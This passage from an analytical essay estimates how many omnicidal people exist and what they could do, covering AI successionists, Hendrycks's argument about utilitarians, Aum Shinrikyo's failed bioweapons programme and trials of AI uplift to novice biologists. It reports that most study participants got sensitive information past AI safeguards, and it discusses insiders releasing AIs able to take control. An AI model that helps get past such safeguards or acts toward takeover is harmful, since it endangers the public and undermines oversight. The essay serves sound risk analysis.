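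In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the label makes this second group easy to overlook. Many people in Silicon Valley, Torres writes, reject succession by a separate AI but still want "posthumans" to replace the human species. They imagine these posthumans as extensions of themselves, perhaps with minds uploaded to computers. Torres counts both groups as favouring extinction. That is fair if "extinction" means the end of the biological species, but someone who hopes to be uploaded expects to survive, and so does not want what Bartkus wanted.

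Successionists also disagree about how humanity should end. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some, including Faggella, explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people, but objects that their position still leaves room for digital species to replace humanity as we know it. A successionist may welcome humanity giving way over many generations through declining births, but be horrified by AI killing everyone in a day.

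| Person or view | All humans dead? | Themselves included? | For good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartkus, judging by his writings | Apparently | Yes | Yes |
| Benatar's antinatalism | By dying out, not by killing | In the course of nature | Yes |
| Successionist content with extinction | Accepted rather than sought | Yes | Yes |
| Successionist who hopes to merge with AI | The biological species may end | No, they expect to be transformed | Yes |

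The third row matters most for classifying successionists, because Torres's conditions require an agent to *want* everyone dead. A person who would accept extinction to bring about a magnificent successor may not meet them, since that person might be just as happy if humanity survived alongside it.

### How many people in AI accept extinction?

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicidal futures, has tried to estimate how common such views are among AI professionals. According to AI Frontiers, he thinks about 5% believe that AI will be better suited to survive, and that humans should embrace this and go extinct as nearly every species does. He thinks about 10% are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior and the universe to be better as a result.

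These figures are impressions rather than survey results. In 2024, Critch wrote that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt okay with causing human extinction to achieve other goals. The estimate came from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had volunteered that humanity probably did not deserve to survive. If nobody belongs to both groups, the two separate figures add up to 15%, which is above the top of the 2024 range (10%).

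Hundreds of conversations are some evidence, especially on a subject that people avoid in public. But the colleagues were not a random sample, and Critch is well known for worrying about extinction, which may attract people with strong opinions about it. The figure could also be too low. Michael Druggan, an employee of Musk's company xAI, announced that he no longer worked there after posting accelerationist opinions online, so others may have learned to keep quiet. The true figure could plausibly be well below 1% or above 10%.

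It is also unclear what the figures measure. They would presumably include the researcher who was okay with extinction "on the cosmic level", though nothing in his remark suggests that he would harm anyone. The 2024 wording refers to people who feel okay with *causing* extinction, which is more alarming than being comfortable with it happening. A proper survey would have to ask separately whether people expect humanity to be replaced, whether they would regret it, and whether they would help bring it about against everyone else's wishes.

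### "Suicidal Compassion"

Dan Hendrycks, a founder of the Center for AI Safety, used Critch's figures in a September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers to argue that utilitarians are a greater danger than accelerationists. The essay, *Suicidal Compassion*, calls utilitarians' influence at AI companies "a severe insider threat".

The essay is about traditional utilitarianism ("total utilitarianism" in the essay), which gives no special weight to human beings. If AI systems become sentient, their well-being will count too. They might feel far more pleasure than people can, exist in far greater numbers, and need less energy for each unit of happiness. The best use of every resource would then be to make AIs happy, even if that left nothing for humans. This scenario is like Knutsson's "Suboptimal Earth", except that an industry is already working on the replacements.

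Hendrycks adds that some utilitarians already think in terms that make human extinction seem less serious. Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life originating on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If humans vanished and happy AIs inherited the cosmos, the loss would be enormous when measured by hx-risk but negligible when measured by x-risk.

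The argument is right that a strict total utilitarian who was sure AIs would be happier than humans, and who had to choose between them, would have to choose the AIs. It is weaker when it moves from the theory to actual people. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names endorse extinction, and says that some utilitarian employees would shy away from the theory's most extreme conclusions. Someone can also accept such a conclusion in theory without intending to act on it, as with Smart's world-exploder.

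Hendrycks answers that utilitarians can be dangerous without wanting extinction. He imagines the public voting to limit the power of AI and keep humans in charge. Some utilitarians might think this would sacrifice an immense amount of future happiness and respond by releasing AIs able to take control, accepting some risk that humans would die out. This is a coherent account of how idealists could cause a catastrophe, but they would be reckless rather than omnicidal. Hendrycks identifies nobody who has planned or attempted anything of the kind.

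The philosophers Carl Shulman and Bostrom, whom it cites, also propose a compromise milder than replacement, in which highly efficient digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium. That share would still be large, since 0.01% of the Sun's output alone is roughly two billion times the energy humanity uses now. A utilitarian would also lose very little by sharing, because giving everything to the AIs could raise total well-being by only about 0.01%, if well-being rises in proportion to resources.

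But the same arithmetic supports Hendrycks's worry. If humans account for so little of the total, anything that made the AIs slightly more than 0.01% happier would make up for the death of every human. The compromise protects people well as long as sharing is possible, but on strictly utilitarian grounds it gives them almost no protection if the two goals really conflict.

Hendrycks also cites people who want to hand control to AI, but their proposals come with conditions. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI should make most high-stakes decisions once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Many people would reject such a drastic transfer of power, but it would not require killing anyone. Hendrycks also quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who argued that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI. Hendrycks acknowledges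 that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler rather than with a democracy.

Utilitarians have their own reasons to want humans to survive and stay in control. In a forum discussion of the essay, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one commenter points out that AIs might have no well-being or might be miserable, and that nobody can be confident they would create a flourishing future. Another argues that even someone who wanted to fill the universe with happy machines would first have to make AI pursue the right goals, since a system with arbitrary goals would not maximise anybody's happiness. A third replies that such a system might still do well for itself while wiping out humans. These are good reasons for caution today, but most would weaken if scientists showed that AIs were conscious and happy.

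Much of the essay's evidence about influence consists of links between AI company staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Such links are weak evidence of what a person believes. The forum commenters note that effective altruists worry about human extinction "almost obsessively", which is hard to reconcile with indifference to it. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) nonetheless considers the movement too open to handing the future to AI. Both can be true, because a person may dread an accidental extinction caused by a machine they see as worthless but be much less troubled by gradual replacement by one they see as worthy.

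Hendrycks proposes that the government block utilitarian influence at AI companies once AI can do more of the research. He also recommends training AI on values closer to common sense, such as Eigenism, a theory that weights concern for others by how closely connected one is to them. A commenter objects that this could justify favouring one's own sex or race, and that the paper setting out the theory gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. The proposal to restrict utilitarians has a more basic problem, because many other theories can also be pushed towards recommending extinction. A rule against everyone who holds such a theory would exclude many people who would never harm anyone. It would also miss any colleagues of Druggan's who quietly agreed with him, and anyone who wanted humanity gone for reasons unrelated to a theory.

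## How rare are omnicidal people?

Nobody has made a sound count of omnicidal people. David Althaus, who has studied malevolent leaders and fanatics, said when asked on a forum that he knew of no quantitative estimate. Writers on the subject have mostly reasoned from the size of the world's population instead.

Torres's 2018 survey is the closest thing to a list of omnicidal people, but it collects individual cases and does not measure how common such people are. It leaves out anyone who kept quiet, as Knutsson noted, and includes people who wanted something less than extinction.

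Most of the famous names fail the three-part test, including Aum Shinrikyo, RISE, Kaczynski, Heemeyer and Lubitz. James Lee's demands were ambiguous, and Eric Harris kept making exceptions. That leaves Guy Bartkus, who appears to pass, judging only by his writings.

An opinion survey could not reliably measure how many people are omnicidal, because the trait is too rare. Suppose researchers asked 10,000 randomly chosen people whether they would kill everyone, and all of them truthfully said no. The researchers could be 95% confident only that the true share was below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow for up to about 2.4 million people worldwide. In practice, a few respondents would say yes as a joke, and they would probably outnumber the sincere ones.

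### The argument from large numbers

Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that people are so numerous and varied that at least a handful must want everyone dead. They appeal to the law of large numbers, under which the share of people in a big population who have some trait will be close to the chance that any one person has it. But the law does not determine how small that chance is. If it is one in a billion, we should expect eight such people among eight billion, and at least one almost certainly exists. If it is one in 100 billion, the chance that even one exists is only about 8%.

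The argument therefore needs only a little evidence that the wish to end humanity is not vanishingly rare. Bartkus and the writer of the Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto both expressed that wish in writing within a few decades of each other. They are unlikely to be the only two people who have had it, so "at least a handful" seems a safe estimate.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom uses similar reasoning to reach a larger number. The hypothesis is that some future technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world became far better at policing and international cooperation. One reason is what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the actors who would destroy civilisation "even at high cost to themselves". He expects a few people to choose almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, and lists ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion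 and curiosity among the possible motives. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment could deter, which would be more than 8,000 people.

Bostrom offers no data for this guess, and it covers a wider class than omnicidal people. He makes it while discussing a world in which one person could easily destroy a city. He also counts civilisation as devastated if 15% of the world's population dies, or if global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. An extortionist who blew up a city would belong to the residual, but would not want everyone dead, because someone has to pay the ransom. Omnicidal people must be a small part of this wider class, but nobody knows what fraction they make up.

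### Why groups should be rarer still

Kallenborn and Ackerman qualify the large numbers by arguing that a world-ending group would need a shared doctrine, and that few doctrines would be suitable. If one person in ten million were omnicidal, a city of ten million would contain one on average, and that person would have no obvious way to find another. A doctrine solves this problem by creating the motive in several people at once and giving them somewhere to meet. The internet also helps, to a lesser degree. If prosecutors were right about Daniel Park, he and Bartkus found each other although they lived in different states.

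Bostrom is much less reassured by the need for a group. He imagines a technology with which five moderately skilled people could kill billions after a year's work, and thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years of the technology appearing. His evidence is that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought weapons of mass destruction and would likely have used them. This is good evidence that groups will kill on a huge scale, but poor evidence about omnicidal groups, because both organisations wanted their own side to survive and might have been put off by a weapon that would also kill their own members.

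### The button formula

The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, warned of "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine". If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of pressing the button in some period, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the risk that at least one presses it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Torres's figure of about 99% comes from this formula, with 500 people who each have a 1% chance per decade.

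The physician and retired US Air Force colonel John Sotos derived a life expectancy for civilisation from the same formula. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017), the median number of years before somebody acts is roughly 0.7 ÷ (*n* × *p*), where *p* is now the chance per year. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives an example. If 3,000 biologists knew how to end civilisation and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the median would be 231 years, or 23 years with 30,000 biologists.

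Sotos suspects that one in a million is too low a value for *p*, but *p* covers every reason for acting, including incompetence and badly designed safeguards, so it can't be used as an estimate of how many people want to end humanity.

The results also depend heavily on how much damage a single attack would do. Sotos describes a 2013 model by Cooper in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of launching a biological attack, which implies about 1,000 attacks in the first year. With the same numbers, civilisation would last about six hours under Sotos's formula. In Cooper's model, however, the population takes 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000, his threshold for extinction. This is because each attack kills about half the population rather than ending civilisation, and a smaller population contains fewer attackers.

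Torres and Sotos both treat the risk from each person as independent from one period to the next. Omnicidal intent may be more like a lasting trait that only a few people have. The formula would then give the chance that a random group of *n* people includes at least one of them, but the group would not pose the same risk again in each period. If the same people have each had a button for ten years and nobody has pressed one, probably none of them is willing to. Most of the remaining danger would come from newcomers and people who change their minds.

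As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one person in ten million is willing to end humanity, or 800 people worldwide. If 10,000 people chosen at random have access to a button that would do it, the expected number who are both willing and able is 10,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.001. If ten million people have access, it is one. The table gives the chance that at least one willing person has access, and shows how much that chance changes if the invented share is wrong.

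| People with access | One in a billion willing | One in ten million willing | One in a million willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10 million | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 million | 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody knows which column is right, so the formula can't be used to determine the risk for most levels of access. It does show that a world with 10,000 buttons is fairly safe in every column if chance alone decides who holds them, and that a world with 100 million is unsafe even in the first column.

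### What if people's choices are linked?

The 99% risk in Torres's example depends on the 500 people acting independently. Suppose instead that they would press the button only in response to the same false alarm, which has a 1% chance of occurring in a decade. Each person would still have a 1% chance of pressing it, but the overall risk would also be 1%, because either all of them would press it or none would.

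Uncertainty about people in general has a similar effect. If we think it equally likely that nobody would ever press or that each person has a 2% chance of pressing per decade, the average is still 1%, but the risk is about 50%, because half the cases carry no danger. Such correlations lower the risk by concentrating the presses in fewer cases, since any press after the first does no further harm.

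Bunching raises the risk if devastation would take hundreds of separate attacks, as in Bostrom's example of easily made city-destroying bombs. He expects the first attack to give everyone the idea. Copycats would make a very large number of attacks much more likely than if each attacker decided alone.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković gives another reason to doubt that *p* is a fixed number. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that the membership of the apocalyptic residual changes, like that of the richest 1%, and that researchers should ask which experiences put someone in it. His answer is the experience of totalitarianism. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade.

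The general point is sound, and it matters for independence because a brutal regime could embitter many people at once. But a novel is weak evidence that totalitarianism produces a significant fraction of the residual. Harris, Lee, Bartkus and the founders of RISE were all Americans, and Asahara built his sect in democratic Japan.

Differences between individuals, by contrast, can make the real risk higher than the formula suggests. Suppose one of the 500 is certain to press and the other 499 never would. Their average chance is 0.2%, and applying the formula to that average gives a risk of 63%, although the real risk is 100%. Sotos shows that the formula can still handle unequal chances if a person who is three times as likely to act is counted as three people, so long as nobody's chance is above about 10% a year. He uses this method to compare humans with a hostile superintelligence. If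 the superintelligence had a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, a figure he chose to be generous, it would add as much risk as 50,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each.

### Who ends up with access?

The invented example assumed that chance alone decides who has a button. In reality, people get access through jobs, training, money and effort, so those who have it will not be a random sample.

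Screening makes the people with access to a dangerous technology safer than average. If checks kept out nine in ten of those willing to end humanity, the expected number among ten million people with access would fall from 1 to 0.1, and the chance of there being at least one would fall from 63% to 10%. Bostrom thinks closer screening could make a real difference while the technology requires specialised equipment and only a small, identifiable set of people can use it. Screening would mostly delay the danger, because the technology might later become easy enough for anyone to use.

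Self-selection makes them more dangerous. Suppose each willing person in the invented example were 1,000 times as likely as anyone else to seek and gain access. The expected number among 10,000 people would rise from 0.001 to about 1, the same as if ten million people chosen at random were given buttons. Sotos describes the extreme case of a person who acquires the means in order to use it. That person's *p* is 1, so it does not matter how harmless everyone else is.

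Long training may filter out omnicidal people even where nobody screens for them. A hospital laboratory threw out Steven Pera of RISE, but Lubitz qualified as a pilot despite his depression. The largest unknown in any estimate of this kind is probably whether self-selection or the demands of a career has the stronger effect, because either could change the result by a large factor.

How much the risk falls when fewer people are willing also depends on how many people have access. In the invented example with 10,000 buttons given out at random, halving the number of willing people would halve the risk, from 0.1% to 0.05%. With 100 million buttons, it would barely reduce the risk, because the expected number of willing holders would fall from ten to five and it takes only one to end humanity.

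Bostrom has the second kind of world in mind when he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. He does not know whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands, so he treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. If the number needed could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, there are four such ranges. Halving the residual moves it down by about 0.3 of a range on a logarithmic scale, which is 7.5% of the four ranges. He therefore puts more hope in preventive policing than in changing what people want.

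### Which types are the most common?

Any ranking of outlooks has to distinguish how many people hold each one from how many of them want everyone dead. Very few of the millions of apocalyptic believers are omnicidal. Efilism has a tiny following, but its goal would leave no survivors.

Lone individuals with private motives are probably the most numerous type, partly because the category includes everyone who doesn't fit the other types, and partly because they don't need anyone else to agree with them.

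People who want to end suffering or life itself may come next, based on a single bombing in Palm Springs. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* says that the FBI had apparently never used the word "antinatalist" in an official crime report before that attack. This suggests that such violence had been very rare, though the FBI may have filed earlier cases under another heading.

There is even less evidence of omnicidal people among radical environmentalists. *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming 2024) reports that recent research finds environmentalists rarely, if ever, use lethal violence, and that large studies of environmental activism have identified only one apparent terrorist, Kaczynski, who did not seek human extinction. These studies count acts, so they would miss anyone who sympathised with the Gaia Liberation Front but never acted.

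Apocalyptic sects have killed far more people than efilists have, but no known sect meets the test for being omnicidal. These sects would rank much higher on a list of people and groups who would kill a large part of humanity.

| Type | Closest case to true omnicide | Likely place by number | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individuals | Eric Harris, with exceptions | First | Moderate |
| Those who want to end suffering or life | Bartkus, judging by his writings | Second | Low |
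| Radical environmentalists | The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto | Third | Low |
| Apocalyptic religious groups | None | Fourth | Low |

One newly discovered diary or sect could change the order of the last three types. If Critch's impressions of the AI industry are roughly right, successionists who would accept extinction may outnumber all four types together, but accepting extinction is different from wanting it. The evidence is consistent with anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand omnicidal people worldwide.

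## How capable is each type?

Even several thousand omnicidal people would pose little danger if none of them had the means to act, and nobody who wanted humanity dead is known to have come close to having them. Gary Ackerman told Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, that in most cases a small group could not destroy humanity without extreme leverage. That leverage would have to come from a powerful technology or from weapons that others had already built.

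### Three pathways

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways in which violence by non-state actors could lead to extinction or global collapse.

The first is an existential attack, which can be direct or indirect. In a direct attack, the group uses its own weapon. "Who would want to end humanity?" argues that biotechnology is the only existing technology that could plausibly put such a weapon within a small group's reach, and notes that experts disagree about how plausible that is. The paper also discusses superintelligent AI and self-replicating nanomachines, but in 2023 it put the immediate risk from both at zero because neither existed. In an indirect attack, the group provokes states into using their arsenals, most likely by drawing nuclear powers into a war. The group would not need to build anything on that scale, but the plan could work only if relations between those states were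 already very tense and political and military leaders reacted exactly as the group hoped.

The second pathway, called an existential spoiler, is to sabotage the measures that protect humanity from some other danger. For example, if an asteroid were heading for the Earth, a sympathiser inside the space agency could delay the mission to deflect it until it was too late. Everyone would die, although the saboteur had not directly attacked anybody. This might take only modest skills, but it is possible only when an asteroid already threatens the Earth. In 2022 astronomers found an asteroid between 1.1 and 2.3 kilometres wide, which they do not expect to cross the Earth's orbit for centuries. Attacking a climate summit would achieve much less, because the leaders could meet again a few weeks later.

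The third is systemic harm, in which terrorists with ordinary aims leave the world less able to cope with other dangers. For example, after an attack with an engineered disease, governments might restrict research that scientists would later need to stop a natural pandemic. A long campaign against terrorism might take money and attention away from other threats. A government might also overreact, perhaps by removing a powerful AI's safeguards so it could hunt for the attackers.

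Kallenborn and Ackerman compare the motivation and capability each pathway requires and how much each pathway depends on circumstances. The table summarises their discussion.

| Pathway | Must the attacker want extinction? | Capability required | Dependence on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Yes | Extraordinary | Lower than for the others |
| Indirect attack | Yes | Very high | High |
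| Sabotage of protection | Usually | Modest | Very high |
| Systemic harm | No | Low to high | High, but lower for stronger attackers |

Luck can partly make up for a lack of capability. A crude assassination could in theory start a war between great powers, though it almost certainly would not. An attack that relied less on luck would take far more skill and money.

They conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". A direct attack would take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one backed by a state, and the other pathways depend on rare coincidences. Ackerman said he would not lose sleep over it at the moment, and he considers sabotage much more plausible than a direct attack.

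Someone who wants human extinction has fewer options than the table suggests. They cannot plan systemic harm with confidence, and an opportunity for sabotage might not arise in their lifetime. That leaves the two kinds of attack, which require the most capability.

The conclusion is a judgement based on preliminary ratings, without a stated probability. Kallenborn and Ackerman also note that the evidence is biased, because it comes entirely from failures and a successful attempt might look quite different. The conclusion's time frame, "near to medium term", is its least secure part, because they expect technologies such as AI to lower the barriers, possibly by a great deal.

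### Why Aum's programme fell short

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of how far a determined group can get, because few others have had its resources and expertise. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the sect controlled about two dozen properties in Japan, had offices in three other countries, and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Its sarin attacks killed people, but its biological attacks are not known to have harmed anyone.

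Much of what is known about the failure comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which came out of a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. The researchers interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on an early stage of the project, writes that apparently nobody had questioned these people in detail about the biological programme before, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the weapons that had killed people.

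One cause was a lack of tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully learn from instructions. The programme's head had a scientific education but had not worked with the kind of organism the sect wanted to use. Danzig said at the report's launch that such work requires "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

The sect was also badly run. Its leaders kept moving to new projects, some of them closer to science fiction, such as giant mirrors in space. It revived its biological programme in 1992, apparently on a whim of Asahara's rather than in response to any outside event. Members went on producing material in bulk without evidence that it would work.

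Secrecy made these problems worse. The sect avoided ordinary suppliers because the police might trace its purchases. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders for land fraud, unaware that the sect was building weapons facilities on the land. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its laboratories.

Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that if the sect had solved one problem, another would probably have stopped it. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological terrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

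Other programmes have had similar trouble. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that success depends on how a programme organises and manages its work, and finds that these factors held back both Aum and South Africa's state programme. Secret programmes suffer most because their members cannot talk freely enough to teach one another. Her later book of the same name draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and identifies lack of access to expertise as the greatest barrier. According to the publisher's summary, bioweapons programmes rarely achieve the expected results, however much money they receive.

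This research explains why Aum failed despite its money. A sect can hire or convert a scientist, but it is much harder to recreate the laboratory, colleagues and years of practice that made the scientist competent. An apocalyptic leader is also likely to be a poor research manager, because followers who believe he is infallible will hesitate to tell him when something does not work.

The evidence is less reassuring about better-managed groups. Bleek thinks Aum failed as much because of its own bungling as because the task was difficult, and that a future group might be less inept. The sect also kept trying after repeated failures. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out its crimes, and each new crime made it harder for them to leave.

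An insider can avoid some of these obstacles. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts of this kind, Aum's programme and the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. The letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them. He died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the conclusion. If the FBI is right, one person with a suitable career succeeded where Aum, a rich sect, had failed.

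Neither case came anywhere near threatening humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that even a nuclear explosion in New York would not be an existential catastrophe, except perhaps through its remote consequences. Many people also overestimated the lesser threat of mass-casualty terrorism. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that after Aum's attack, senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared followed.

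### How motive limits the choice of means

People who want a particular kind of catastrophe need more skill than people who only want destruction, because they have to control the outcome. RISE, for example, planned to repopulate the Earth. Radical environmentalists also need a catastrophe that other species would survive. A nuclear war would not meet that condition, so the indirect attack that Kallenborn and Ackerman consider most likely would make little sense to a consistent environmentalist.

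Someone who wants to end suffering faces the strictest limits, because no real weapon is as quick and painless as the one in Smart's example. War, famine and disease kill slowly and usually leave survivors, so a careful negative utilitarian would reject almost every means anyone could obtain. An efilist would have to end animal life too, which would be even harder.

A person who hates everyone would rule out far fewer methods, because they need not care how people die or what happens to the planet. But the people who fit this description have mostly been lone individuals, who have the fewest resources.

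Some passive apocalyptic groups that would never build a weapon could still become dangerous through sabotage. A believer who thinks a catastrophe is God's will doesn't need to cause it, only to stop others from preventing it. In their article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a spiritual leader who decides that a higher power has sent an asteroid and attacks the mission to deflect it.

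These limits restrain only people who understand the likely consequences of their actions. RISE's founders, who reportedly hoped to restart humanity with eight couples, judged those consequences poorly.

### Does AI help people without training?

AI could weaken the main barrier that stopped Aum if it gave unskilled people expert-level help. Researchers have tested this by giving novices difficult biology tasks and comparing those who had AI with those who had only the internet.

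Novices do much better on computer-based biology tasks when they have AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not making full use of them. *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI were still usually wrong.

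The largest trial in a physical laboratory found no clear benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that model skills someone could misuse. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, according to *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*.

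There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and more than a doubling. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Many people took this result as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested that explanation by reading the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, the original analysis had implied that 56 people with AI reached the hands-on stage with a sound plan, and 12 of them succeeded. The reanalysis found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage for people with a workable plan was therefore up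 to 41% rather than 21%, and bad advice from the AI explained part of the failure. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice might not have helped everyone as much. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes behind the bad advice.

Both trials used models from around mid-2025, which are now well out of date. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial, describes the result as a snapshot and calls for more measurements. The trial is good evidence that AI gave untrained people little help in the laboratory in summer 2025, but weak evidence about what it can do for them now.

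Governments and companies have reported larger effects. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, finds that models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. This is consistent with the trial, in which a few people also succeeded. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found that its models gave novices notable help with tasks related to biological weapons. Earlier trials of this kind were very small, some with eight to ten people.

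### Safeguards and what remains disputed

Anthropic's results contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level, which requires stronger protection against misuse and theft. Companies also use classifiers, which are automatic filters that detect and block dangerous requests. The laboratory trial ran without these filters, so it measured what the models could do rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

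In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. That is a poor result for the models they used, but only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, so the figure is weak evidence about that model's stricter protections.

AI companies also monitor their users. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and objects that no law required the company to act. The cases don't prove that any of the scientists wanted a weapon, let alone that they wanted to kill everyone. But these users were scientists, whereas most of the trials were of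 novices.

Governments have begun to spend more on defence. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British laboratory that will use AI to protect against biological threats. The government will provide up to £300 million, and companies have also made commitments.

Experts still disagree about how much protection inexperience gives. According to George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI does not remove the barrier because new tools require new expertise. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that some misuse would take only basic laboratory skills, and that relying on inexperience is a weak security strategy. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider the existing measures sufficient. MI5's director general warned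 that AI could change the biological threat. In the same month, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported AISI's finding that models still struggled to complete one design task from start to finish.

The two sides are partly discussing different dangers. Jia and colleagues are concerned with anyone who might use biology to cause harm, which is far easier than killing everyone. Many thousands of trained biologists already have the skills that the laboratory trial tested, but those skills alone would not let them end humanity.

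Small improvements could still matter. Suppose a project has five stages, and a group has an independent 50% chance of getting through each one. Its chance of completing all five is about 3% (0.5⁵). If AI raises each chance to 60%, the total rises to about 8% (0.6⁵), two and a half times as high. But if one stage has only a 1% chance of success and AI does not help with it, the total cannot exceed 1%, however easy the other stages become. Much of the dispute is about whether such a stage exists and whether AI will help people through it.

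AI help for experts probably adds more to the risk of extinction than AI help for beginners. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can let less skilled people use specialised tools and let experts test far more designs than before. It adds that laboratory work may become automated. If so, the need for hands-on skill would protect us much less than it did in Aum's time.

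### Comparing the types

The types differ in skills, money, cohesion, patience and access to dangerous facilities. The table is based on the best-known cases, so one unusual person could change an entry.

| Type | Skills | Money | Cohesion | Patience | Insider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic groups | Some trained scientists | Millions of dollars (Aum) | Strong in the inner circle | Years | Possible through sympathisers |
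| Radical environmentalists | Mixed, from students to a mathematician (Kaczynski) | Little | Weak in RISE | Two months (RISE) to 17 years (Kaczynski) | Brief (Pera's hospital laboratory) |
| Lone individuals | Vary widely | Their own | Not needed | From an impulse to over a year | Possible through a job (Lubitz) |
| Those who want to end suffering or life | Enough for a bomb (Bartkus) | Little | Two men at most | At least months | None known |

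Apocalyptic groups have been by far the most capable type, since no other type has combined money, scientists and loyal members. But they want some people to survive. Bartkus came closest to wanting no survivors, and he killed only himself. This mismatch between ability and motive has protected humanity so far, although the pattern is based on few cases and may not last.

Small groups have struggled with cohesion because any recruit can go to the police, as two of RISE's did. AI agents that could do the work of recruits would remove that risk and let one person attempt what used to take a team. They would help less with patience, because a project of several years requires someone to keep wanting humanity dead through setbacks and changes of mood, and people driven by despair or a sudden grievance may not manage that.

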